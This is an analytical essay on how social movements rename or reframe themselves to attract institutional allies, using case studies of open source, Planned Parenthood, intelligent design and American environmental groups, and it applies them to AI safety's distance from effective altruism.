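# How movements change their names to win allies: free software, environmentalism, alternative protein and AI safety

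## What a change of label is meant to do

A movement that wants a law, a grant or a company's cooperation needs the support of officials, foundations or managers, and some of them will keep away because of its name or the ideology the name brings to mind. Several movements have responded by changing their name, and sometimes dropping the ideology as well, while continuing much the same work.

In January 1998, software that anyone may run, study, change and share was usually called "free software". In February, a small group meeting in California settled on "open source". *Open Source Pioneers Meet in Historic Summit* (1998), a press release from the publisher O'Reilly & Associates, announced on 14 April that the developers of some of the best-known programs had met a week earlier and now preferred the new term. Their programs included Linux, an operating system; Apache, the web server behind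 more than half of all web sites; and Sendmail, which routed over three quarters of the internet's e-mail. The new name involved no change to the programs. In *It's Still Free Software* (1998), Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, had pointed out in February that the software would give its users the same freedom under any name, but he insisted that the choice of name mattered.

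Changing the label from "free software" to "open source" did not change the code or the freedoms that came with it. Yet Christine Peterson (2018), in *How I coined the term 'open source'*, recalled a spring when every week another company seemed to announce plans to take part, and Stallman thought the change mattered enough to argue against it in public.

Relabeling means deliberately changing how a movement names or describes itself in order to change who will work with it. This excludes insults coined by opponents and gradual, unplanned shifts in vocabulary. Movements can relabel for reasons other than embarrassment. Peterson recalls that the problem with "free software" was that newcomers thought it meant software that cost nothing. Eric Raymond, the programmer who did most to spread the new term, had a more political reason. In a comment under Peterson's article, he said he had liked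 "open source" for being "ideologically neutral". Both had businesses in mind, so the change counts as relabeling on either account.

A change of label can be only a new name, or it can also bring a new argument for the same demand or a new kind of organisation to make that argument. The switch to "open source" brought all three within a month in 1998. Raymond and the programmer Bruce Perens founded the Open Source Initiative that February. According to its official history (Open Source Initiative, 2006), the people who adopted the term wanted to make their case on "pragmatic, business-case grounds" and to distinguish it from "free software", a label they thought philosophical and political.

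The three differ in how much a movement gives up and in how easily it can reverse them. A new name alone leaves the movement's demand intact, but a new argument may not. Someone who defends open code because it is more reliable has no argument to offer a customer whose closed program works well, whereas someone who defends it as a matter of freedom still does. An organisation founded under a new label also gains an interest in keeping it. A year after the change, Perens (1999), in *It's Time to Talk about Free Software Again*, explained that the new name had been a way of introducing outsiders to free software, and proposed returning to that subject now that they had noticed. By then the Initiative's board had taken on the job of explaining and protecting the words "open source".

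### Audiences, money and moderation

Sociologists use the word "framing" for a movement's choice of which problem, cause and remedy to present to an audience. The April press release, for example, lists flexibility, innovation, reliability and speed of development as advantages, all of which matter to a manager buying software. It does not list the user's freedom as an advantage.

In *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986) identified four processes by which a movement's way of seeing things comes to fit that of the people it hopes to recruit. They drew on fieldwork on two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements. Frame bridging reaches people who already agree with the movement but whom nobody has organised. Frame amplification makes a value that people already hold more vivid. Frame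 extension takes up concerns that are incidental to the movement's aim but important to the people it wants to recruit. Frame transformation is the most demanding, since people must replace an old understanding with a new one.

The business case for open source looks like frame extension. Reliability had been a side benefit of free software, and the new framing made it the main argument. Such a move risks letting the borrowed concern crowd out the original one. But Snow and colleagues studied individuals deciding whether to take part in a movement, whereas a company can adopt a program without sharing the movement's beliefs.

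That last point is close to the central idea of resource mobilization, the approach McCarthy and Zald (1977) set out in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*. Earlier sociologists had mostly held that movements arise when people grow discontented, come to share a belief about the cause, and act. McCarthy and Zald were willing to assume that any society contains enough discontent to supply a movement, so that its growth depends on whether somebody can gather money, labour, facilities and legitimacy. They illustrate this with Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for the elderly. Pensioners' groups formed to lobby for it only after the legislation was before Congress, and a lobbying group created by the trade union federation AFL-CIO did the organising.

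McCarthy and Zald also distinguished adherents, who believe in a movement's goals, from constituents, who supply its resources. Conscience constituents supply resources but would not benefit directly from the movement's success. Some supporters, they added, may have no commitment to the movement's values. This is often true of institutional allies, meaning companies, government bodies, foundations, professions or parties whose support brings money, access or legitimacy. They need a description of the work that they can publicly endorse, and relabeling provides one.

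McCarthy and Zald warned that their theory relied heavily on American cases and on organisations of the left. In *Soc 924*, an annotated reading list for graduate students, the sociologist Pamela Oliver judges some of the article's hypotheses clearly wrong and others quite useful.

Outside funding tends to go with professionalization, the shift from volunteers and protest to paid staff, lawyers, lobbyists and large donors. Suzanne Staggenborg's study of American abortion-rights organisations is the standard example. According to the summary in Oliver's lecture slides, *Organizational Issues* (2014), paid activists introduced formal rules and membership lists, kept their organisations going through bad years, turned to more conventional tactics and made coalitions easier.

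It is harder to tell whether the money also changes what a movement asks for. The best-known claim that it does comes from J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert, who in 1986 combined newspaper counts of black American protest with records of grants to civil rights organisations. The grants followed the protests and went mainly to moderate, professional groups, such as the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. Jenkins and Eckert argued that the grants "channeled" the movement in a moderate direction. The money declined after 1973, when the disruption was over.

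Later writers often cite the study only for the channelling, but its results were more mixed. *Organizational Issues* also records that some grants went to known militants, apparently to help them, and that the funding did not seem to distract the movement from the Black Power agenda.

Edward Walker's *Beyond Channeling and Professionalization* reviews two explanations of why foundations end up funding moderate groups. In one, foundations knowingly back moderates to protect their own place in society. In the other, this can happen without anyone intending it, because organisations need grants to survive and funders' reporting requirements suit groups with professional staff. Walker thinks both explanations are too narrow. He cites Tim Bartley's research on timber certification, which found that foundations funded certification schemes but not the groups that might boycott timber companies,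 yet protest and certification sometimes helped each other.

A dispute over the NAACP shows how hard it is to tell whether a funder steered an organisation or agreed with it. Megan Ming Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, argues that in the late 1920s the NAACP's biggest funder, the Garland Fund, drew it away from its campaign against lynching and towards fighting school segregation. She calls this movement capture. As evidence, she coded the minutes of the NAACP's board from 1911 to 1940 by subject. She also points out that the organisation was badly short of money by 1925 and that the largest donation it had ever received was for work on education. John Fabian Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, once held that the NAACP had coopted the Fund, but he now prefers "mutual remaking", in which black organisations and labour unions changed one another through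 their dealings with the Fund.

Francis is more convincing on the sequence of events. But Witt's history makes it hard to treat the Fund as having a single aim, since its board approved the grant by one vote, over the opposition of Communist members who wanted the money to go elsewhere.

A movement that expects funders to dislike its name may also moderate itself before any of them has offered money. The result may look much the same as if funders had captured it, even though none has spoken to it. This would be hard to detect from grant records.

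A coalition is a set of groups that act together on a demand without sharing all their reasons. Cohesion is how far the people inside a movement share aims, cooperate and see each other as on the same side. In the software case, the groups formed a coalition with little cohesion. The Open Source Initiative worked with Stallman's Free Software Foundation to persuade antitrust authorities to impose friendly licensing terms on a set of patents. Yet *Why "Free Software" is better than "Open Source"*, a statement by Stallman's GNU Project, describes free software and open source as separate movements.

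### Four questions

The same issues now face people who work on AI safety, the research and advocacy that aim to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. An early source of people and money for the field was effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Effective altruism lost much of its public standing in November 2022 with the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors. Since then many people in AI safety have described their work without mentioning effective altruism, while some of their opponents have emphasized the connection. AI safety needs legislators, companies and voters who have no interest in effective altruism, which raises the question of what a change of description can get from them and what might be lost by it.

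Earlier movements have been through something similar. In each case, effective altruism's counterpart is the founding movement, meaning the older movement or ideology that the relabeled group came from and keeps its distance from. Four questions make the cases easier to compare.

1. Whom did the new label win over? An ally that had refused the movement under its old name is much better evidence than one that might have come anyway.
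2. What demand did the movement drop? Sometimes the answer is none. Sometimes the demand stays in the founding documents and nobody presses it any longer, which is easy to miss.
3. What became of the people who kept the old name? They may lose members and money to the relabeled group. They may also be useful to it, or harmful, simply by being more extreme, which sociologists call the radical flank effect.
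4. Could opponents attach the old name again? If they can show that the same people and the same money stand behind the new one, they may undo the change and add a charge of concealment.

A movement that changes only its name keeps its old members, but critics can most easily show that the change is superficial. If it also changes its argument, staff and donors, it can answer that criticism far better, but it may then have little in common with the people it left behind.

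### The trouble with remembered cases

The few well-known relabelings are weak evidence about what the next one will do, because people remember the ones that worked. "Open source" has an official history and twentieth-anniversary articles, but a group that changed its name in the same year and closed two years later would probably have neither. Walker notes a similar criticism of research on what movements achieve, that scholars have sought out successful campaigns. A success rate calculated from famous cases would be misleading because it leaves out the failures.

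There is also no control group for the 1998 name change, and other events that year could have produced the same result. Netscape, then a leading maker of web browsers, had announced that it would publish its browser's source code before anyone at the February meetings proposed the new term. O'Reilly & Associates quoted its chief executive, Tim O'Reilly, as saying that the press had paid little attention to such software until then. *Something big happened in 1998*, a comparison of how often each term appears in English-language books, finds that "open source" took off as the Initiative was founded. This is good evidence that the term spread, but it can't separate the effect of the term from the effect of Netscape's announcement, which would have given people a reason to write about the software under any name.

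The civil rights grants could be misread in a similar way. They rose through the 1960s and fell after 1973, following the level of disruption. A moderate group that took a milder name in 1965 would have seen its income rise and might reasonably have credited the name.

Much of the testimony comes from participants, often the winners, and they disagree even on simple facts. The Open Source Initiative places the decisive meeting in Palo Alto on 3 February. Raymond's *The Origins of 'Open Source'* gives the same date but puts the meeting in Mountain View, and Peterson dates it to 5 February. Raymond nonetheless endorsed her account as matching his recollections "in every respect". Their accounts of motives, and of how much difference a word made, therefore deserve some caution.

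Such cases can still show that an outcome is possible and what steps led to it. They are most informative when part of the movement kept the old name, because both groups then faced the same companies and newspapers over the same years. Free software and open source come close to such a comparison, but the programmers who adopted the new name were not a random sample of the movement, since many of them already wanted to do business.

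## 1942 and 1987: birth control becomes planned parenthood, and creationism becomes intelligent design

In 1942 the Birth Control Federation of America, the country's largest birth control organisation, became the Planned Parenthood Federation of America, a name it still uses. A less successful renaming came in 1987, when a small Texas publisher replaced the word "creation" with "intelligent design" in a school biology book. In 2005 a federal court held that the book's subject had not changed. Unlike most failed renamings, this one left a full record, because lawyers had shown the judge the book's drafts.

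### A name that men would support

Margaret Sanger began campaigning for contraception in the 1910s, and people came to associate the term "birth control" with her. She founded the American Birth Control League in 1921. In 1939 it merged with the clinical research bureau she had also founded. The management firm John Price Jones arranged the merger, and D. Kenneth Rose of that firm became the new federation's national director. According to the Margaret Sanger Papers Project's *Birth Control Organizations*, members voted for the new name, Planned Parenthood, at a special meeting on 29 January 1942.

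Mary Lasker, an officer of the federation, recalled in the oral history *Mary Lasker* (Lasker, 2006) that her husband Albert had suggested the name "Planned Parenthood" between 1939 and 1941 because it "sounded more constructive" and would meet less public opposition. Albert was one of the best-known advertising executives in the country, but he probably did not invent the phrase. Time's *Medicine* column from early 1938 shows that the League had already picked it as the slogan for its spring campaign.

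Mary Lasker thought the old name was a handicap because, to the average person, it seemed to prohibit children. Men were especially hard to recruit. She said the subject embarrassed them and that some chose to believe birth control meant no sex at all. Albert expected men to find the new name more acceptable. This mattered because the federation needed doctors, health officials and large donors, most of whom were men.

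The federation's leaders, largely businessmen and male physicians, wanted public health programmes to take on contraception, if only unofficially, so they emphasised child spacing, which was less political. According to History of Knowledge's *Freedom through Knowledge*, "birth control" had suggested contraception for couples who already had too many children, whereas child spacing meant planning births from the start of a marriage. A doctor could recommend spacing on health grounds without taking a view on whether a woman should have children at all.

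The organisation changed to suit this audience. Shortly after the renaming, it replaced an advisory council of prominent citizens with a council of medical specialists. It also issued a pamphlet for nurses, *The Nurse and Planned Parenthood*, in which Boyle, Cohen and colleagues urged them to take their full share in the programme, under medical supervision. Cohen was assistant director of the national body for public health nurses, so the federation was reaching nurses through their profession's own officials.

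The clearest early gain was in radio. In 1942 the federation persuaded national networks to broadcast its annual meeting for the first time. Parry (2010), in *Broadcasting Birth Control*, found that by 1944 many more local stations seemed willing to carry its programmes than a few years earlier. But the new name was only one of several possible causes. Mary Lasker believed that NBC had broadcast its first half-hour on birth control only because of her husband's influence with its executives, who were still afraid of Catholic complaints. The war had also made radio a trusted medium for public causes.

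Public opinion had shifted before the name changed. Parry cites a *Fortune* report that 63 percent of Americans believed in birth control in 1936, and a January 1940 Gallup poll in which 77 percent approved of government-supported clinics providing it. A 1936 federal court ruling ended the treatment of contraceptives as obscene under national law, and the American Medical Association endorsed birth control the following year. Some officials stayed hostile, including Frances Perkins, the Secretary of Labor, whose department ran the Children's Bureau. She told Mary Lasker that she did not believe in planned parenthood. The new name probably made support less awkward for people who already half agreed, but there is little sign that it converted anyone who objected to contraception itself.

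### Sanger's objection and the feminist aims

For Sanger, "birth control" stood for women's power over their own lives, and she thought the organisation that gave it up was complacent and too cautious. Mary Lasker recalled that Sanger also had a personal objection, because the words were bound up with her work and she disliked the idea that people "had to be pampered" with different ones. According to Today in Civil Liberties History's *American Birth Control Federation Changes Name to Planned Parenthood*, the organisation's leaders too regarded the new term as a euphemism, and adopted it because the old one alienated potential supporters.

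Sanger stayed on as honorary president, sat on the board and remained the main link to many of the large donors. In WNYC Studios' *When Republicans Wanted Abortion Rights*, the historian Jill Lepore gives a harsher account, in which the doctors in charge pushed Sanger out because they found her too feminist. The honorary title is consistent with both accounts. Sanger turned to international work and to the search for an oral contraceptive, which she helped to raise money for. Free software and open source became separate movements, whereas Sanger, the best-known defender of the name "birth control", went on raising money for the organisation that had dropped it.

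The feminist historian Linda Gordon made the standard criticism of the new name in *Birth Control and the Eugenists (Part 2 of 2)* (1977). She argued that birth control began among radicals, especially feminists, and had become by the end of the 1930s a staff organisation of experts lobbying on other people's behalf. In her account, Planned Parenthood completed a move from women's rights to family stability and population control. For a long time it served only married women. Its spokespeople avoided suggesting that a woman might want no children, and defended small families on grounds of health and economy.

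Much of the movement's loss of feminist aims happened before 1942, and Sanger had a large part in it. Gordon describes Sanger moving during the 1920s towards eugenics, which sought to improve the population by selective breeding. Sanger had written in 1919 that the chief issue of birth control was "more children from the fit, less from the unfit". At the international conference she brought to New York in 1925, four of the eleven sessions dealt with eugenics and none with women's problems. Gordon thinks the campaigners stopped finding feminism useful more than they renounced it, since eugenicists offered them support that socialists had withheld. In 1940 a former president of the American Eugenics Society told the federation's annual meeting that the two movements were almost indistinguishable. The renaming therefore cannot have caused the loss of feminist aims, though it made the loss official.

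James Reed, another historian of the movement, describes much the same change but judges it more favorably. According to Parry's summary, Reed holds that the campaigners left class politics behind and gained a badly needed ally in the medical profession. Gordon and Reed disagree mostly about whether gaining that ally justified abandoning class politics.

Parry argues that historians may have exaggerated the retreat, because campaigners went on provoking outrage and censorship in film, radio and television. One of her examples is *Freedom from Fear*, a radio drama that Planned Parenthood produced in 1943. In it, a factory nurse finds that women workers dread their husbands' army leave because they could lose their jobs if they became pregnant. The nurse persuades the managers to provide birth control information, health services and job guarantees for pregnant women, so the drama addresses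 women's work as well as their health. But Parry also finds that campaigners toned down the language of sexual liberation to get on the air. Her evidence is stronger for the federation's willingness to court controversy than for its feminism.

According to the Sanger Papers Project, the organisation did not make women's reproductive rights its first commitment again until the mid-1960s, more than twenty years after the vote. Meanwhile, its clinics remained the most reliable source of contraceptives in the country. They did not grow especially fast. In 1938 the League guessed that no more than 200,000 married women used the nation's 374 birth control clinics, and in 1960 Planned Parenthood's centres had just over 300,000 visitors. The two counts measure different things, but they don't suggest that the friendlier name brought a rush of patients.

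### From "creation" to "intelligent design"

The second renaming began in June 1987, when the Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana law in *Edwards v. Aguillard*. The law required public schools that taught evolution to also teach creation science, which presented the biblical account of creation as a scientific theory. The Court ruled that the law promoted religion and so violated the Establishment Clause, the part of the First Amendment that forbids government to establish a religion. The ruling still allowed schools to teach other scientific theories of origins for a genuinely secular purpose, which gave creationists a reason to describe their textbooks as something other than creationist.

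The Foundation for Thought and Ethics, a Christian publisher in Texas, had such a textbook in draft, which came out in 1989 as *Of Pandas and People*. In October 2004 the school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, voted 6–3 that students should hear about "gaps/problems" in Darwin's theory and about other theories, including intelligent design. The board wanted biology teachers to read ninth graders a short statement that, according to Education Next's *A Setback in Dover*, described evolution as a theory and "not a fact" and recommended *Pandas*. Parents sued. Earlier rulings had excluded creationism and creation science from public schools, so the board's witnesses argued that intelligent design was significantly different from both (DelFattore, 2017).

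The plaintiffs' lawyers subpoenaed the drafts of *Pandas*, and Barbara Forrest, a philosopher at Southeastern Louisiana University, read them in chronological order. In her expert report, she traced the book to a 1983 manuscript called *Creation Biology Textbook Supplement*. She concluded that *Biology and Creation* (1986), *Biology and Origins* (1987) and *Of Pandas and People* (1987) were all revisions of that text.

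Forrest found the most telling difference between two drafts from 1987. The earlier one still used creationist vocabulary. In the later one, she wrote in the journal of the National Center for Science Education, "intelligent design" had replaced that vocabulary, and a new footnote cited the *Edwards* decision. Somebody evidently made the substitution in a hurry, because in one sentence "design proponents" had replaced only the middle of the word "creationists", leaving "cdesign proponentsists".

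The definition stayed almost word for word the same. Early drafts defined creation as the abrupt beginning of the various forms of life through an intelligent creator, with their distinctive features already in place. The published book defined intelligent design as the belief that these forms "began abruptly through an intelligent agency, with their distinctive features already intact". Forrest also charted how use of "creation" and related words fell, and use of "design" rose, after the Supreme Court's ruling. The ACLU's *Expert Witness in Kitzmiller v. Dover Says Intelligent Design is Disguised Creationism* summarised her testimony as showing very little change in the book's content. The ACLU was on the plaintiffs' side, but the judge reached the same conclusion.

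In *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005), Judge John Jones of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania found from the drafts that the old definition of creation science matched the new definition of intelligent design, that the writers had systematically replaced about 150 uses of "creation" and related words, and that they had done so shortly after *Edwards*. Each finding alone might have had an innocent explanation, but together they led Jones to conclude that the publisher had deliberately changed the words without changing the content.

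Jon Buell, the publisher's president, testified that "creation" had been only a "placeholder" in one of the drafts until the writers settled on a better word. Forrest replied that "creation" and related words appeared throughout all the early drafts, in the same documents that already used "intelligent design". The bigger problem with Buell's defence was that the writers had defined intelligent design exactly as they defined creation, so the two ideas were the same even if they had meant intelligent design all along.

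Supporters of intelligent design have since made the better argument that even the early drafts left open whether the intelligence was supernatural, whereas the creation science in *Edwards* was openly religious. This would make *Pandas* an unusual sort of creationism, but it would not show that the revision changed the theory.

Jones asked whether a reasonable observer who knew the policy's history would see it as official approval of a religion, and whether the board had acted for a religious purpose. The drafts were relevant to the first question because such an observer would know how intelligent design originated. On the second, he relied mainly on the conduct of the board members, some of whom had talked about creationism at public meetings and later denied it under oath. He found that intelligent design was not science and barred the policy.

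### Why exposure hurt only one of them

Planned Parenthood's link to birth control was public, so no one needed a subpoena to find it. Sanger was the federation's honorary president, its clinics supplied contraceptives as before, and people went on using the old words. The link did little damage because most Americans already approved of birth control. The federation had also changed more than its name. By the end of the war it offered marriage counselling and help with infertility.

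"Intelligent design" kept the old definition. The Supreme Court had excluded creation science because of its content, so only a change of content could have let it back in. The Dover board is also weak evidence that the label had won anyone over, because its majority already wanted an alternative to evolution in the classroom. Of the four questions to ask about a relabeling, the deciding one here was whether opponents could attach the old name again. Once the plaintiffs had the drafts, they could use the new name against the people who had adopted it, because its timing suggested a motive.

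Lobbying movements seldom face quite this test. Jones had to rule on whether a policy was religious, by a legal standard, after hearing witnesses under oath. A foundation officer or health official has no such duty, and may work with a renamed group knowing it is the one they avoided last year. Similarly, a radio station could broadcast advice on child spacing without endorsing anything Sanger had written.

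The plaintiffs in Dover also had a legal advantage, because courts had already barred public schools from teaching creationism and proof that intelligent design was a continuation of it could defeat the school board's policy. Most relabeled groups come from movements that are merely unpopular, so proof of the connection may embarrass a group or lose it a nervous ally without disqualifying it from anything. Lobbying groups also rarely have to hand over their drafts, although a legislative committee can demand documents and a reporter can look up old web pages.

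In November 2005, six weeks before the ruling, Dover's voters removed all eight school board members who were standing for re-election. The cost of the lawsuit and the national attention may have influenced them as much as their opinions of intelligent design. The new board did not appeal the ruling.

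## 1967 to 1990: environmental groups become professional lobbies

Between 1967 and 1990 the American environmental movement acquired lawyers, lobbyists, economists and budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars. Its groups also changed much of their argument, but the movement had the same name in 1990 as on the first Earth Day in 1970. Planned Parenthood, by contrast, had changed its name and its organisation together.

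### The movement around Earth Day

The movement's oldest groups were clubs devoted to wild land, birds and fishing. Their leaders usually settled disagreements with government officials in private. That began to change in the 1950s, when the federal government proposed two dams inside Dinosaur National Monument, a protected area in Colorado and Utah. The Sierra Club, founded in California in 1892, fought the plan in public. *From Conservation to Environment* (Young, 2008) argues that this campaign introduced a new kind of politics, based on confronting officials and appealing to the public's emotions. The club had 7,000 members in 1950. According to *Give Earth a Chance* (Rome, 2003), membership doubled in the 1950s, doubled again by 1965 and then tripled by 1970.

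Rome attributes the wider movement's growth in the 1960s largely to liberals who wanted more public spending on things like clean air, middle-class women who organised locally, and the young. Among the young, the counterculture wanted to live closer to nature, and by one estimate half a million Americans spent some time in rural communes in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The New Left, the student radicals who opposed corporate power and the Vietnam War, had at first hardly thought about nature. Their best-known manifesto, the Port Huron Statement of 1962, mentioned the environment only in a warning about natural resources. Many radicals took more interest after January 1969, when an oil well leaked onto the beaches of Santa Barbara, California, and thousands of people in the normally Republican town joined protests against the oil companies.

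Earth Day, on 22 April 1970, brought these groups together. Senator Gaylord Nelson had proposed a national teach-in and hired Denis Hayes, a 25-year-old former student president, to run it. About 20 million people took part. Hayes invited business leaders and conservative officials to speak, but described the aim in radical terms. He told the crowd in Washington that politicians and businessmen were "talking about filters on smokestacks while we are challenging corporate irresponsibility". He also attacked Americans for consuming more than half the world's raw materials. Many on the New Left were unconvinced, and their magazine *Ramparts* called Earth Day "the first step in a con game", according to a critical history of the large environmental groups in Z Magazine (1997).

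According to Rome, young people also gave the cause its new name, "the environmental movement". This was the only change of name in the period, and it linked the cause more closely to protest, since student activists called their own side "the movement".

### A lawsuit about mosquitoes

The professional wing began on Long Island, New York, where the authorities were spraying the pesticide DDT on coastal marshes to kill mosquitoes. A group of local scientists who met monthly in their living rooms noticed that osprey eggs there were breaking in the nest. One of them, Charles Wurster, wrote to a newspaper about the spraying, and the lawyer Victor Yannacone called him the night the letter appeared. Wurster told the story in the Environmental Defense Fund's *DDT wars and the birth of EDF* (2015).

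Yannacone, whose battle cry was "Sue the bastards", took the mosquito commission to court with affidavits from the scientists. Within weeks a judge ordered the commission to stop using DDT. The order stood for a year, until he dismissed the case because the scientists had no financial stake in it and so lacked standing, the legal right to sue. Even so, nobody sprayed DDT on Long Island again. Local people had written to newspapers and congressmen for ten years without result, so the scientists thought it was worth combining science and litigation again. In 1967 ten people signed the papers for the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), which had no office, staff or members. In 1970 a federal appeals court accepted its right to sue, and in 1972 the government banned most uses of DDT.

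Wurster remembered a lawsuit of this kind as "just this side of bomb throwing". Older groups were wary too. EBSCO's *Environmental Defense Fund Is Founded* records resistance from the bird-protection group the National Audubon Society, although one of Audubon's funds later helped to pay for the litigation.

Yannacone, who wanted the courts to recognise a constitutional right to an uncontaminated environment, had left EDF by December 1969. According to an account on his own website, *Environmental Defense Fund original Resolutions 1967–1969*, the founders had expected EDF to last no more than five years, and it abandoned its original plan to argue for that right in open court. He also complained that EDF had forced him out to accommodate the Ford Foundation, then the main funder of public-interest law. *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order* (Sabin 2015) cites notes of a December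 1969 meeting at Ford that describe Yannacone as someone who "could not be advised, guided or controlled". Sabin also notes that Yannacone and his colleagues disagreed about much else, so the meeting notes are better evidence that Ford distrusted him than that it caused his departure.

### Ford's money and its conditions

Ford's influence on the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) is clearer. In 1970 a group of New York lawyers was fighting a power plant on the Hudson River, and some law students, mostly at Yale, wanted to start a firm to represent victims of pollution. The two groups merged on Ford's recommendation, according to SNAC's *Natural Resources Defense Council*. Sabin calls the merger forced. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, says Ford had given the NRDC $2.6 million by 1977. EDF received $994,000 between 1971 and 1977, and the Sierra Club's legal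 fund $603,000.

Ford made another new law group, the Center for Law and Social Policy, wait more than a year for its first grant, until the center had put establishment lawyers on its board. Ford also pressed a founder, Bruce Terris, to give up his post in the local Democratic Party or leave the center. He left for private practice before the money came. Marian Wright Edelman, who ran a law group concerned with poverty, said foundations wanted "nice, respectable boards" and that she would not go to Ford for money because of its conditions.

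The Ford Foundation had reason to be nervous, because Congress had questioned its president about its grants in 1969. In 1970 the tax authorities refused the NRDC a tax exemption and threatened to end foundation support for the whole field. The authorities backed down that November, after the NRDC had won the support of Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, and of several of President Nixon's own appointees.

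In letters to officials, the NRDC's supporters presented its environmental lawyers as an alternative to campus revolt. Boris Bittker, a Yale law professor, told the Treasury Secretary that the students had shown "devotion to action within the established institutions of our society" at a time of despair on many campuses. A law dean wrote that such firms helped teachers persuade students that violence was unnecessary. The revolt probably made this argument much more persuasive.

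### Laws, experts and members

Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act at the start of 1970. It required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects in advance, and campaigners could sue agencies that failed to do so properly. Environmental lawyers used it and an older pipeline law to help delay the trans-Alaska oil pipeline for more than three years. A much stricter Clean Air Act followed in December 1970, and laws on water pollution, endangered species and drinking water came soon afterwards.

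These laws gave an advantage to groups with expert staff. Congress set the general aims but left agencies to set many of the limits on particular pollutants, so a group that wanted a stricter limit needed scientists who could dispute the agency's figures and lawyers who could challenge its decision. EDF was also hiring economists by 1973. Graff (2001), a member of EDF's staff, adds in *Development of a Leading Environmental NGO* that tax rules restricted how much such groups could lobby, which pushed them towards the courts. But litigation rarely changed a policy on its own, he writes, and over the years EDF did more of its work by negotiating with officials and companies.

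The Sierra Club had one full-time employee in its Washington office in 1970 and seventeen in 1986, according to *Environmentalism Turns 16* (The Nation, October 1986). In *Ecology and Interdependence*, Mitchell counted almost 90 full-time lobbyists in Washington for the leading national groups in 1985.

Members paid for much of this, even though people benefit from clean air whether or not they contribute. Mitchell found that eleven national groups together grew from 819,000 members in 1969 to 1,994,000 in 1983. He partly credits direct mail, which let people join by posting a cheque in a prepaid envelope. But campaigns on disarmament, poverty and gun control also recruited by mail, with far less success. Mitchell used surveys of group members and the general public to test whether people joined because they expected the environment to get worse, and the results consistently supported this.

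If Mitchell is right, a hostile government would help environmental groups recruit members. The Nation reported that James Watt, President Reagan's first Interior Secretary and a radical opponent of conservation, had increased many groups' membership by as much as 90 percent. David Brower, who had led the Sierra Club in the dam campaign, complained that Donald Hodel, the Interior Secretary in 1986, followed the same policies as Watt but failed to make environmentalists angry enough to join.

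UC Santa Barbara's *Lecture Notes on Environmental Issues* reproduces membership figures from Kirkpatrick Sale's 1993 history of the movement:

| Group | 1959–66 | 1970 | 1980 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Club | 20,000 | 113,000 | 165,000 | 650,000 |
| Audubon Society | 41,000 | 81,500 | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Wilderness Society | 27,000 | 54,000 | 50,000 | 350,000 |
| Izaak Walton League | 52,000 | 53,600 | 52,000 | 50,000 |
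| National Wildlife Federation | 271,000 | 540,000 | 818,000 | 5.6 million |

The last figure probably counts more than paying members, since Z Magazine puts the federation's membership at nearly one million at about the same time. EDF had 150,000 members in 1991 and the NRDC had 170,000. Professional staff did not guarantee growth. The Wilderness Society shrank slightly during the 1970s, when Congress was passing most of the environmental laws, and then grew sevenfold in the 1980s, the decade of Reagan and Watt.

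Budgets rose faster than membership. According to Z Magazine, the ten largest groups together spent less than $10 million in 1965, $218 million in 1985 and $514 million in 1990, figures apparently not adjusted for inflation. Some of the money came from commercial ventures. The Christian Science Monitor's *The nature lobby moves off the trail and onto Capitol Hill* reported in January 1987 that the Sierra Club's product catalogue had brought in more than $2.5 million the previous year and that the club now had its own Visa card. Some members asked how the club could do this to its founder, the naturalist John Muir.

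### The Group of Ten

On 21 January 1981, the day after Reagan's inauguration, the heads of nine national environmental organisations met at the Iron Grill Inn in Washington: the Sierra Club, the Audubon Society, the National Wildlife Federation, the Izaak Walton League, the Wilderness Society, the NRDC, EDF, Friends of the Earth and the Environmental Policy Center. The head of the National Parks and Conservation Association joined later, making ten. Robert Allen of the Henry P. Kendall Foundation organised the meeting, and the hosts were funders who wanted to give millions of dollars to the common cause, according to *The Group of Ten Meets for the First Time* (Delaney, 2023).

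The leaders feared that Reagan would sell public land and weaken pollution standards. They kept meeting regularly, paid for projects jointly and signed one another's press releases. In the mid-1980s they also held talks with the heads of Du Pont, Exxon Chemical, Union Carbide, Dow, American Cyanamid and Monsanto, some of the companies with the worst reputations for pollution. In 1985 the leaders published *An Environmental Agenda for the Future*, a joint programme with eleven sections on subjects from nuclear issues to cities. The group had stopped meeting formally by the end of the decade.

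Delaney credits the united front with preventing Reagan from dismantling environmental regulation. It may well have helped, but Democrats controlled the House throughout his presidency, the courts could overrule his agencies, and Watt had provoked much of the public. Delaney also thinks the talks persuaded the companies to take more responsibility, but doesn't identify anything they changed as a result.

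### Earth First!

Dave Foreman had been chief lobbyist for the Wilderness Society. He told The Nation that in that job he had begun to feel tempted by the idea of becoming Assistant Secretary of the Interior, and that working in Washington made lobbyists friendly with the agencies they should criticise. In 1980 he helped found Earth First!, whose slogan was "No compromise in defense of Mother Earth".

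Its supporters took their tactics partly from Edward Abbey's 1975 novel *The Monkey Wrench Gang*, in which four friends sabotage developers' machinery. Supporters drove spikes into trees to damage chain saws, poured sugar into the fuel tanks of bulldozers and chained themselves to trees. A manual edited by one of the founders insisted that the targets were machines and tools, never people. Timber companies, and even some Forest Service staff, called them terrorists. The Christian Science Monitor found that many supporters had left the traditional organisations because they wanted to act more directly.

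Brock Evans, the Audubon Society's lobbyist in Washington, dismissed Earth First! by asking how many acres it had saved in the last few years. Foreman replied by asking how many acres the Washington groups had given away. Earth First! had protected little land itself, but neither man addressed whether it made the lobbyists' demands look more reasonable.

They also disagreed about which arguments to use. Douglas Wheeler, the Sierra Club's executive director, had found that congressmen responded better to the cost of logging than to a dislike of cutting down trees. One government study estimated that timber sales in national forests lost taxpayers $621 million in 1985. Foreman was willing to use economic arguments but thought that a group relying on them alone had accepted its opponents' view of what mattered. He had a point, since an argument about cost can't be used to defend a forest that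 would be profitable to cut.

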